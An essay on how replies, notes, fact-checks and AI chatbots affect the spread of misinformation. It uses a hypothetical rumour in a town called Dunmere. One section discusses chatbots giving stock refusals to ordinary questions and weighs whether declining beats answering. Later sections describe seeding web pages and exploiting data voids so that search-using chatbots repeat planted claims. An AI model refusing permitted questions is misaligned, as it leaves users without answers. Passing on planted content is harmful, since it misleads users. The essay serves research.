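*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version of X's ranking code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply dropped to 5. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose author used AI to help read the new code, still puts a like at 0.5 and counts about sixty predictions in all. None of the predictions it lists distinguishes a reply that agrees with a post from one that attacks it.

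Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a Dunmere resident will like the group's post and a 1% chance that they will reply. With the August weights, each adds 0.05 to the score, for a total of 0.10. If an argument breaks out over the post and the model raises the chance of a reply to 3%, the total doubles to 0.20. With the 2023 reply weight, the total would have risen from about 0.19 to 0.46.

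The weights multiply predicted engagement, not counts of actual replies, so a reply does not directly add five points to a post's score. It helps the post only if it changes the model's predictions of what other users will do. That is plausible because engagement history was among the 2023 model's inputs, but the published weights don't show how much difference one more reply makes.

The same sum can also lower a post's rank. JOPR gives a report a weight of −234, so if the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the resident will report the post, it subtracts 0.234, more than the row had added. The system then ranks the post below everything with a positive score. But it makes a separate prediction for each user, so a hateful post could rank low for people likely to report it and high for people who would rather argue, or who agree with it.

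A reply is likely to reach fewer of the replier's followers than an original post would. According to JOPR, the system reduces a reply's score to 75% of its original value when the user follows the replier, but doesn't reduce the score of an original post from the same account. When a reply does appear in a follower's feed, the post it answers appears too, because the system drops any reply whose parent post fails to load.

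People who post provocative content have had a reason to keep arguments going. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes an early set of weights from 2023 in which a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75 reposts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that platforms often adjust their weights, so such figures go out of date quickly.

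Experiments show that engagement ranking changes what people see, but they compare whole feeds, so they cannot isolate the effect of replies. Li and Gao cite a 2025 audit by Milli and colleagues, in which X's timeline amplified divisive posts that users said they did not want. Nature Asia (2026) describes an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed showed them more posts by conservatives and activists and demoted posts from traditional news outlets.

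Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts about the 2024 US election would spread under different scoring rules. Their data give some reason to doubt that rebuttals drive the spread of misinformation. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility websites, compared with 46.4% for posts that linked to high-credibility ones, while likes and reposts made up a larger share for the low-credibility group.

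They propose holding back a post until the model predicts it will draw enough replies and quotations, which they class as thoughtful engagement. In the simulation, this reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts, whereas adjusting the weights did little or made things worse. But an angry rebuttal would also count as thoughtful under this rule, so a post written to start a fight, like the one in Dunmere, might pass more easily than a dull falsehood.

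### When researchers replied to hateful posts

To find out whether replying spreads a post, researchers would have to reply to some posts at random, leave others alone, and compare how widely each group spread. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with 2,102 xenophobic posts by Twitter users in the United States. Some of these users received no reply, and the others received one within 24 hours from an account run by a member of the research team.

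Some of these replies only expressed disapproval. The rest asked the author to see things from the minority's side by imagining the lives of the people attacked, recalling a time when the author had been attacked online, or reading about what members of the group had experienced. The researchers then followed the authors and their posts for four weeks.

| | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective messages |
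|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who deleted the post | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes for the post | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Average reposts | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The perspective messages clearly increased deletions, but they did not clearly reduce the share of recipients' later posts that were xenophobic. Recipients sent back 418 answers, of which 180 repeated the insult or attacked the replier and 13 were apologetic.

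The posts with replies collected fewer likes and reposts, although they should have collected more if replies usually amplified posts. The difference in reposts could easily be due to chance. The difference in likes is more convincing, but it is also no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

The researchers counted a deleted post as receiving no likes, so deletions explain some of the drop, but probably not much. If the posts that authors deleted were otherwise typical, the extra deletions would have lowered the average only from 1.98 likes to about 1.90, but it fell to 0.91. Gennaro and colleagues suggest that the replies discouraged bystanders from showing support.

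That is good news for anyone who wants to answer a hateful post, but likes don't measure how many people saw it. A post could reach more people and still get fewer likes if the new viewers came to watch the argument or were embarrassed to be seen approving. The posts were also obscure, with about two likes each, and the accounts that answered them presumably had few followers. We can therefore infer little about what happens when a celebrity, or a chatbot that everyone on the platform knows, answers a post that is already spreading.

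The researchers considered sending a neutral message to some of the people who wrote hateful posts, to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of getting any reply at all. They decided against it because neutral replies might make the posts more visible.

### AI replies and their effect on authors

The main field experiment with AI-written replies measured only their effects on the users who received them. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, randomly assigned 2,664 Twitter users who had posted hateful content to one of five groups. One group got no reply. Two got generic, prewritten messages that either appealed to empathy or warned that such posts could damage the user's reputation. For the other two, Meta's Llama 3 model wrote replies with the same aims, tailored to each post.

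Over the next two weeks, the researchers recorded whether users deleted the post, how many more hateful posts they wrote and how toxic their language became. The generic warning reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not and may have made users' language more toxic. This may be because people recognized the tailored messages as machine-written and felt deceived or lectured.

Bär and colleagues mention earlier research on AI-written replies that looked at views and likes, but set it aside because those measures don't show whether a post's author behaves better. They are, however, the measures that matter for amplification.

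*Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021) found a different side effect of public replies. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues replied with fact-check links to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political stories. These users' later reposts were more partisan, more toxic and from lower-quality sources, but their original posts did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that a public correction makes people think about their social standing instead of accuracy.

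This experiment did not measure the false story's audience. But reposts spread material, so the corrections in effect increased the circulation of other bad material. If a stranger corrects a group member in Dunmere, that member might drop the vegetable story and repost something worse. That would count under A, the harm from rewarding or provoking the group, not N.

Newer work suggests tailoring can help if designers choose the right information. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. Readers found replies more persuasive when the model had seen the preceding conversation and some of the commenter's past comments. Several more elaborate methods made the replies worse. The readers were paid raters, so the experiment does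 not show how the original commenters would have reacted or how many people would have seen their comments.

### Whether an argument draws a crowd

Most replies to hateful comments don't seem to start a big argument. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2024), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, collected nearly 1.4 million Reddit comments from 2020 to 2022 and identified 21,845 as hateful. On average, each hateful comment drew 1.56 direct replies, and only 2.36 further comments followed each reply. Conversations tended to be less civil after replies that were longer or had more angry words, and more civil after replies with more positive words.

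*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter between 2015 and 2018. Replies that stated a plain opinion without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they offered no facts. In Dunmere, "I like having these families in the gardens" might therefore calm a thread better than a reply citing crime figures. Neither study assigned the replies at random or counted how many people read the discussions.

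A bot's replies may also influence whether bystanders speak up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, built a chatbot called Civilbot to answer hateful posts. They showed its answers to people who disliked hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. Participants generally found the bot credible but its reasoning shallow. Some felt encouraged to speak up, while others felt that the bot had already spoken for them. When it argued badly, some lost interest and others wanted to step in and do better.

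These were reported attitudes and intentions, not actual replies. But they suggest a conflict between objecting to a post publicly and limiting its reach. Advocates of counterspeech want bystanders to join in, so that immigrants can see from the many objections that the group is isolated. A ranking system that predicts replies may treat those same objections as evidence that the post is interesting.

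### Labels and notes

A label or note avoids this conflict because it corrects a post without adding a reply. It also appears on the post itself, so anyone who finds the post later sees the correction, whereas a reply informs only people who open the thread or see the reply in their feed.

On X, volunteers write such notes through a program called Community Notes. Other contributors rate them, and a note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree in their ratings find it helpful. In 2025 Isaac Slaughter and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, and estimated how far the posts with notes would have spread without them. Once they appeared, the notes seem to have reduced reposts by about 46%, replies by more than a fifth and views by about 14%.

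Over the whole life of a post, however, reposts fell by only 11 to 12% and views by about 6%, because most of the spreading happened before a note appeared. Among posts about which users had asked Grok, Bobek and colleagues found that the median first note came 10 hours after the post and the median first helpful note after 21 hours. Contributors wrote 8,018 notes for these posts, and raters found only 18.8% of them helpful enough to display.

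AI might shorten the wait for a note. In July 2025 X began to let AI programs propose notes, and a program can draft one within minutes. That saves time only on the writing, because human raters still have to read the note and agree on it. A large number of AI drafts could also give raters more to read.

Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more replies were much more likely to attract requests for a note, written notes and helpful notes. This is a correlation, and popular posts attract more replies and more notes anyway. Still, it suggests that a busy thread may bring a correction to a post as well as new readers.

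### Fact-checks on Facebook

Facebook has relied on professional fact-checkers, and *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) measures how their work affects a story's reach. One of the researchers spent 18 months, starting in December 2021, in the fact-checking unit of the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), recording which stories the fact-checkers proposed at their daily meetings. The stories they proposed but decided not to pursue served as the comparison group.

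Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories that AFP rated "False". Users were more than twice as likely to delete their posts once a fact-check appeared. Users whose posts belonged to a fact-checked story also became less likely to share misinformation later, the opposite of what Mosleh and colleagues found. One of many differences between the studies is that a stranger corrected the Twitter users in public, which may feel more like an attack than a label from the platform does.

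The 8% does not isolate the effect of telling people the truth, because Meta put prominent labels on posts rated false and also used the rating to limit their distribution, according to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. The comparison group also has a weakness. AFP left some stories alone because it lacked time, but others because it could not find definitive evidence, and a claim that is hard to check may spread differently from one that is plainly false.

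An earlier randomized experiment found a much larger effect among people who saw a fact-check. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European elections. Those who also saw a fact-check shared the statements about 45% less. The gap between 45% and 8% resembles the one between the immediate and lifetime effects of Community Notes. Corrections can greatly reduce sharing, but many people see a claim before the correction exists or never see the correction.

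Meta ended the fact-checking program in the United States in January 2025 and replaced it with its own version of Community Notes. It has renewed many of its contracts with fact-checkers elsewhere through the end of 2026, according to Indicator, but plans to extend the notes to the rest of the world. A system that depends on volunteers reaching agreement would then replace one in which a small professional team chooses what to check.

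### Chatbots that users tag in public

A chatbot can answer much sooner than volunteers can agree on a note. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to respond. Users had asked Grok first on 85.7% of the posts that eventually received a helpful note. Most of the delay before Grok's replies came from users, who tagged it a median of about five hours after the thread began.

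Wack and Warren report that Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and to a bot from the AI company Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic, so the two bots may be correcting different audiences.

The accuracy of the answers is harder to establish. Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts, and Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Many of the posts were evidently hard to judge. Bobek and colleagues, citing the same team, give Grok's figure as 54.5%. xAI has since replaced Grok-3.

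In Wack and Warren's newer sample, the verdicts from Perplexity's model matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, counting only posts that Perplexity's model could resolve. Two models can make the same mistake, though. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers had no source to check the verdict against.

Chatbots also respond to many posts that have no note. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 15.6% had received a note, and only 3.3% had one the public could see. Grok's answers outnumbered the posts with a visible note by about thirty to one.

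Some of this gap arises because X does not display notes that confirm a post, and Grok judged about half of the posts on which it gave a verdict to be true. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 confirming notes. A chatbot can say that a claim is correct, which can help someone who wrongly doubts a true report.

Most Grok answers add little publicity to a post. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so the bot usually serves the person who asked more than a wider audience. A few answers reach far more people, which the median doesn't show.

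### The people who see the post but not the reply

The 44 views are of the answer, so they do not measure how many more people saw the original post because someone asked about it. A request to Grok is an ordinary reply, so it can affect the post's ranking before Grok answers.

The formula for the Dunmere rumor assumes that newly reached people see the claim inside a correction. But if a reply leads X to show the group's post to more people, some of them will scroll past it without opening the thread. They will see the rumor without the fact-check that kept belief from rising in the experiments by Ecker and colleagues.

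It doesn't take many such viewers to cancel the benefit of a reply. Suppose 44 people who have already seen the post read a chatbot's answer about Dunmere, and one in ten of them gives up the belief, so the answer removes about four believers. If one in twenty people who see the post alone comes to believe it, 88 extra viewers would undo that. With a note, those 88 people would see the correction along with the rumor.

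Nobody has yet measured those extra viewers well. Gennaro and colleagues come closest. Their results suggest that replies don't amplify a post, but they used human replies and counted likes and reposts rather than views. None of the field experiments described above assigned AI replies at random and then tracked the reach of the original post. Researchers could easily do this by having a chatbot answer some randomly chosen posts and not others, then comparing the public view counts over the following days. Only X could say how many of the viewers were new to the claim or had read the answer.

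The risk of carrying a post further is probably greatest for automated accounts that search for hateful posts and answer them uninvited, as in the experiment by Bär and colleagues. Such an account may write the first reply an obscure post gets. When a user tags a chatbot, at least one person has already replied, so the bot adds a correction to an existing thread.

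## What assistants do when asked about a false or inflammatory claim

A resident of Dunmere who privately asks an assistant whether immigrants are stealing vegetables could get four kinds of answer. The assistant might decline to discuss the subject, confirm the rumor, or say that it is false and explain why. It might also give a muddled answer, treating the thefts as real for several paragraphs before admitting that nobody has confirmed them.

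Since July 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a database of false claims, has tested how often chatbots repeat, rebut or ignore such claims.

### How NewsGuard tests chatbots

For each audit, NewsGuard's analysts usually give every chatbot 30 prompts, three about each of 10 false claims that are spreading online. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is written as if by a propagandist. In Dunmere, these might be "Are immigrants stealing vegetables?", "Why does the council let immigrants steal vegetables?" and "Write a breaking news story about the vegetable thefts."

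NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts responses into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. A response that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation, so this category includes some muddled answers.

The headline rates usually average the three kinds of prompt, which can hide large differences. In *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, Blachez (2026) tested the French company's chatbot on false claims about the war in Iran. The chatbot repeated the claims in half of its English responses. It repeated them for only one of the 10 neutral prompts, which simply asked whether a claim was true, compared with six of the 10 leading prompts and eight of the 10 malicious ones.

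NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the harder prompts because real users don't always approach chatbots neutrally. Some want confirmation of what they already believe, and some want propaganda. That is a good reason to test prompts from all three kinds of user, but a single average is little help in judging how chatbots respond to any one kind.

The malicious prompts also complicate the scoring of refusals. If someone asks for a fake news story, declining is a good response, but NewsGuard classifies a bare "I cannot provide an answer" as a non-response, which counts as a failure.

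### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

Chatbots often declined to discuss the news in 2024 but had largely stopped doing so a year later. Before the 2024 British general election, Google's Gemini often refrained from answering questions about it, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses across the 10 chatbots tested fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while repetition of false claims rose from 18% to 35%.

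Debunks, which the headline leaves out, rose from 51% to 65%. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 points and debunks by 14. But the chatbots were less reliable when they did answer. They debunked 74% of the claims they responded to in 2024 (51 of every 69), compared with 65% in 2025.

NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". Companies gave their chatbots live web search, which let them answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to propaganda sites. Fewer refusals cannot explain the rise in errors from Perplexity's chatbot, which debunked every claim in August 2024, according to The Decoder. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that it repeated false claims 47% of the time a year later. Because each chatbot supplied a tenth of the responses, Perplexity accounts for almost 5 points of the 17-point overall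 increase. The rate for Anthropic's Claude did not change over the same year.

The choice of months matters even more. The first audit in the series found far more false answers than the August 2024 audit. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports 90 false answers, 88 non-responses and 122 debunks for that first audit. Talbot and Olson (2025) give the June 2025 figures in *AI False Claims Monitor*, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the July figures.

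| Audit | False | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

In NewsGuard's audits, non-responses fell steadily after August 2024, but false answers rose and fell with no clear trend. If NewsGuard had compared the first audit with July 2025, it could have reported that false answers had fallen by a third and debunks had almost doubled.

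Such swings are likely when each audit uses only 10 claims. In June 2025 NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran, and six said yes. They were repeating an error that The Telegraph and another established news outlet had published. One such claim accounts for a tenth of an audit's prompts, so it can noticeably raise the overall rate.

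NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in chatbots appearing to have a serious problem. It sells AI companies testing that it says reduces failures by two thirds or more, and it licenses its database of false claims to them. This doesn't make its counts wrong.

NewsGuard's results can change greatly depending on how it counts refusals. In its June 2024 audit of Russian disinformation, 389 of 570 responses contained no misinformation, including 144 refusals, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. NewsGuard's later monitor counts refusals as failures. Reuters' *DeepSeek’s chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit* reported that the Chinese chatbot had an 83% fail rate in early 2025, because it repeated 30% of false claims and gave vague or unhelpful answers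 to another 53% of prompts. The earlier method would have counted 70% of DeepSeek's responses as containing no misinformation.

### The audits of 2026

In January 2026, the chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The rate was lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025.

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 pro-China falsehoods and reported the neutral and leading prompts separately from the malicious ones. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24% of English responses and 33% of Mandarin ones. Across both languages, ChatGPT had the lowest rate, 13%, and DeepSeek the highest, 40%. The systems tested included Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, both more than a year old by then, so the averages may understate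 how well current assistants perform.

This audit also recorded a kind of evasion that is worse than declining. Inflection's chatbot refused an English request to write a post about a Taiwanese minister's supposed banquet because the post would spread unverified claims. When NewsGuard made the same request in Mandarin, the chatbot ignored it and replied with the government slogan that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". It neither repeated nor corrected the false story.

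Results for a single chatbot rest on very few responses. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) found that Claude repeated pro-Russian falsehoods in response to five of 30 prompts, compared with three of 45 in an audit a year earlier. Chance could easily produce that difference. The more specific worry is that Claude cited Russian state-affiliated media every time it repeated one of these claims to a typical user.

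### Chatbots compared with search engines

A false answer does more harm if the user could easily have found a true one elsewhere. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) therefore compared chatbots with ordinary web searches. NewsGuard supplied its fact-checks of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers from both organizations wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story, but no malicious ones.

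In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. It also collected the AI-written summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo sometimes place above their links.

NPR checked whether each AI answer began by directly answering the question or challenging its false premise, whether it accurately analyzed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR labeled an answer that did all three a debunk and one that did none a complete fail. It labeled anything in between muddled, which it also treated as a kind of failure.

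On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. All six chatbots and Google's summary rejected the premise.

For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search results, and the AI summaries failed more often. Overall, the summaries still debunked the stories more than half the time. Google's usually did, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

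This measure is lenient to both search results and chatbots. A page of links passes if one relevant link is sound, even if the user never clicks on it, and a chatbot can repeat the falsehood at length and still pass by expressing some doubt at the end. NPR noticed that chatbots sometimes gave such answers while search summaries tended not to, which may explain part of the gap between them.

The clearest example came from Meta AI. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point and described what had supposedly "been reported". Le Point had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI first said that it could not find official confirmation in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and repeated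 this at the end. A reader who stopped after the first few lines would have seen the false claim attributed to a respectable magazine, without that caveat.

Google objected that many of the responses counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The first objection has some force against the three-quarters figure, because NPR did not count partly helpful answers as debunks. It is weaker against the comparison with search engines, where an answer counted as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. If the questions are rare, fewer people receive bad answers, but those who do are still poorly served.

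Two tests found that chatbots got roughly a quarter of questions about false claims wrong, which is a poor record for an encyclopedia but a good one compared with a page of search results. NPR's headline was that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". But NewsGuard's headline for its audit of pro-China claims, published a few weeks earlier, emphasized that chatbots exposed users to misinformation. That audit found false answers to 24% of the English questions.

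### Conspiracy theories and hateful questions

NewsGuard and NPR mostly tested assistants on recent news stories and scored their answers for accuracy. A question about a hateful conspiracy theory also tests whether the assistant treats the hatred as a reasonable point of view.

In November 2024, Queensland University of Technology researchers posed as a "casually curious" user and asked seven chatbots, including two versions of Grok, about nine conspiracy theories for *Just Asking Questions*. The models are now obsolete, so the results are better evidence of how safeguards can go wrong than of what current assistants do.

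Chatbots' safeguards varied greatly between conspiracy theories. The chatbots usually countered claims that the US government had staged the September 11 attacks or that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They were often noncommittal about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, presenting conspiracy theories and the official findings as equally credible. The researchers suspect that companies concentrated their safeguards on racism, national traumas and well-known political controversies, partly to avoid a scandal.

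The chatbots' responses also varied between hateful questions. They were especially likely to express disapproval when the researchers asked a question based on the claim that Jewish elites want white people to die out. They more often recommended reliable sources when the question was based on the claim that Muslims are replacing white people. This difference is uncertain because the researchers' coders agreed least about which responses expressed disapproval. The type of response matters because a user who is rebuked learns that the question was offensive, while one who is given a good source could also learn why the claim is wrong.

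The audit also tested the claim that Haitian immigrants in the United States were eating people's pets, which is very similar to the Dunmere rumor. The chatbots regularly contradicted it and often expressed disapproval, but they were less likely to direct the user to a source than they were with other theories. Someone who is angry about immigration has little reason to reconsider if a chatbot scolds them without giving evidence.

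A chatbot can also undo its own debunk by recommending sources that promote the false claim. When the researchers asked Grok where to learn more about September 11 as an "inside job", it responded that it had provided extensive information against the theory. It then recommended websites that promote the theory, with a warning that others had criticized them. In Dunmere, the equivalent would be telling the resident that there had been no thefts and then linking to the fringe group's page. Even if the resident believed the correction, they might find several new rumors there.

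In the Queensland audit, the wording of the questions made little difference. Chatbots countered the theory in 78% of responses to leading questions and 73% of responses to neutral ones. But Mistral's chatbot did far worse on leading questions about the Iran war. One likely explanation is that most theories in the audit were already well known and thoroughly refuted, so a chatbot could easily recognize a false premise. A false premise about last week's news is harder to recognize because the chatbot may find few sources that contradict it.

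The researchers suggest training chatbots to recognize conspiratorial ways of asking and to respond firmly whatever the topic. They argue that companies cannot keep up with new rumors simply by adding theories to a list of topics that trigger pushback. Such training could help with a rumor as obscure as the one in Dunmere. But some conspiracies are real, as the researchers note, citing Watergate. If a resident asks why the council is hiding a report, the assistant cannot tell from the wording alone whether the report exists, so it would have to check the facts before pushing back.

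### When declining is better than answering

A refusal doesn't help someone who has already heard a rumor, but it also avoids giving them a false answer. Whether the assistant should answer therefore depends on how often it would be right, and on how much right and wrong answers change people's beliefs.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about the Dunmere rumor, and it debunks the rumor for 750 of them and confirms it for 250. If one in ten people who receive the debunking give up the belief, and one in ten who receive the false answer adopt it, there will be 75 fewer believers and 25 more, a net reduction of 50. These rates are invented, but making them equal is reasonable because Costello and colleagues found that a model could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as lower it. With equal rates, answering leaves fewer believers than not answering whenever the assistant is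 right more than half the time.

By this standard, the chatbots in NPR's test should clearly answer. The change between August 2024 and August 2025 looks slightly harmful, because false answers rose by 17 per 100 prompts and debunks by only 14. The change since NewsGuard's first audit looks beneficial, with about 5 more false answers and 24 more debunks per 100 prompts. But a third of the prompts imitated propagandists, who have no honest belief to correct, so we can't tell from either comparison whether ordinary users gained.

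The calculation also assumes that people who get a refusal stop asking, but they may not. In the Queensland audit, Gemini gave stock refusals to 36 questions, and the one the researchers quote suggested trying Google Search. NPR's results imply that this could be bad advice today, at least for foreign propaganda, because the chatbots failed less often than the search results. A frustrated user might also go to a less careful chatbot, which in 2024 could have been Grok. In Dunmere, the user might turn to the group's own page, which would certainly offer an answer.

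A refusal can also look like concealment. The Queensland researchers suggest that bluntly shutting down a line of questioning may do nearly as much damage as endorsing a conspiracy theory. They base this partly on the backfire effect, for which later experiments found little support. But people can find a refusal suspicious even if corrections don't backfire. A resident who thinks the council is covering up thefts could take an assistant's refusal as more evidence, and the assistant would have offered no facts to the contrary.

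Audits with scripted prompts cannot measure how often users react in these ways, because there is no real user to follow after the refusal. The Queensland researchers call for experiments on which responses keep curious people from going deeper into conspiracy theories. So far, the harm from sending users elsewhere is plausible but unmeasured, whereas the audits show directly that chatbots sometimes give false answers.

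Assistants have the strongest reason to hold back during breaking news, when there may be no reliable account to find. The six chatbots that confirmed the story about Chinese cargo planes would have done better to say it was too early to know. But waiting for a fact-check does not always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after it had written about that material.

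An assistant that is unsure can still say what it has found and where the claim comes from. When NPR's testers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data. A user can judge the claim from that answer even without the true number. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation, which would have been far more useful in the first sentence.

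The assistant can decline a malicious request and still address its subject. If someone asks for a breaking news story about the vegetable thefts, the assistant can refuse to write one and add that the gardeners have reported no thefts.

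## What silence and rebuttal leave for AI systems to learn from

An assistant can tell a Dunmere resident that the gardeners have reported no thefts only if somebody has published that fact. AI systems use what newspapers and fact-checkers write for people in two ways. An assistant with web search can look up pages and base its answer to a user's question on them. Developers also train models on large amounts of published text, which shapes their answers even when they don't search. An editor who ignores a rumor and a neighbor who rebuts it therefore both affect what assistants later say about it, including to people who never saw the original argument.

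### How a searching assistant fills a gap

Silence can leave a data void, a search term for which little reliable material exists. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Hardly anyone searched for the name, and most of the results came from websites that automatically generate a page for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the place could have reached the top of the results and controlled what most people saw, because fewer than 3% of Bing searches led to a second page.

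Dunmere is just as obscure. Suppose its newspaper decides that the rumor has not reached the tipping point and prints nothing, while the fringe group puts up a page about the "Dunmere vegetable thefts". A resident asks an assistant about the thefts. The assistant searches for them, and only the group's page matches. It summarizes that page in the same even tone it would use for an encyclopedia entry. On an ordinary results page, the resident might have noticed that the only relevant link led to an unfamiliar website, but the summary makes this much easier to miss.

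Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how easily someone could deliberately get invented claims into chatbots' answers. They made up 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red, and published one web page about each. Then they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The planted page influenced the answer or appeared among its sources in 31% of the 504 responses. The study cost $1,080.

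The 31% includes answers that cited the page but warned the user about it. Of the 149 answers that used or cited the planted content, only 40 contained a warning, so about 22% of all responses passed on an invented claim without one. Skeptical questions drew more warnings, but neither they nor switching to a different chatbot clearly kept the content out.

Where the page was published mattered far more. Pages on new websites that the researchers had not submitted to Google never appeared in an answer, while pages on a website more than six years old did best. Claims attached to recent news were the most likely to appear. Loaded questions, such as why governments were using 5G towers to push people into the countryside, worked least well, perhaps because they triggered the chatbots' safeguards. The Dunmere rumor is both local news and a loaded accusation, so it is hard to say which pattern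 it would follow.

### Deliberate seeding or missing coverage

Researchers disagree about how much of this manipulation happens in practice. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard believed the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. Pravda had published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots run on.

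Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that the grooming was working. They put 13 prompts based on Pravda's claims to four chatbots, repeated them from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda websites appeared in 34 responses (8%), but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. Almost all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite such websites because they find nothing better. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims that they flagged as disinformation.

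However, the same pattern could result from deliberate manipulation. A propagandist trying to reach chatbots has good reason to write about details that nobody else covers, or to invent them. Lawfare describes a story about a fictitious Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen. A search for that name would at first lead mainly to the people spreading the story. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids are artificial. Links also mainly show what a chatbot found by searching, so we can't tell from them whether Pravda's articles have influenced models through training.

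An editor deciding whether to stay silent does not need to know why a page was written, because a page with no competing sources can reach an AI assistant whether or not its author intended that. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

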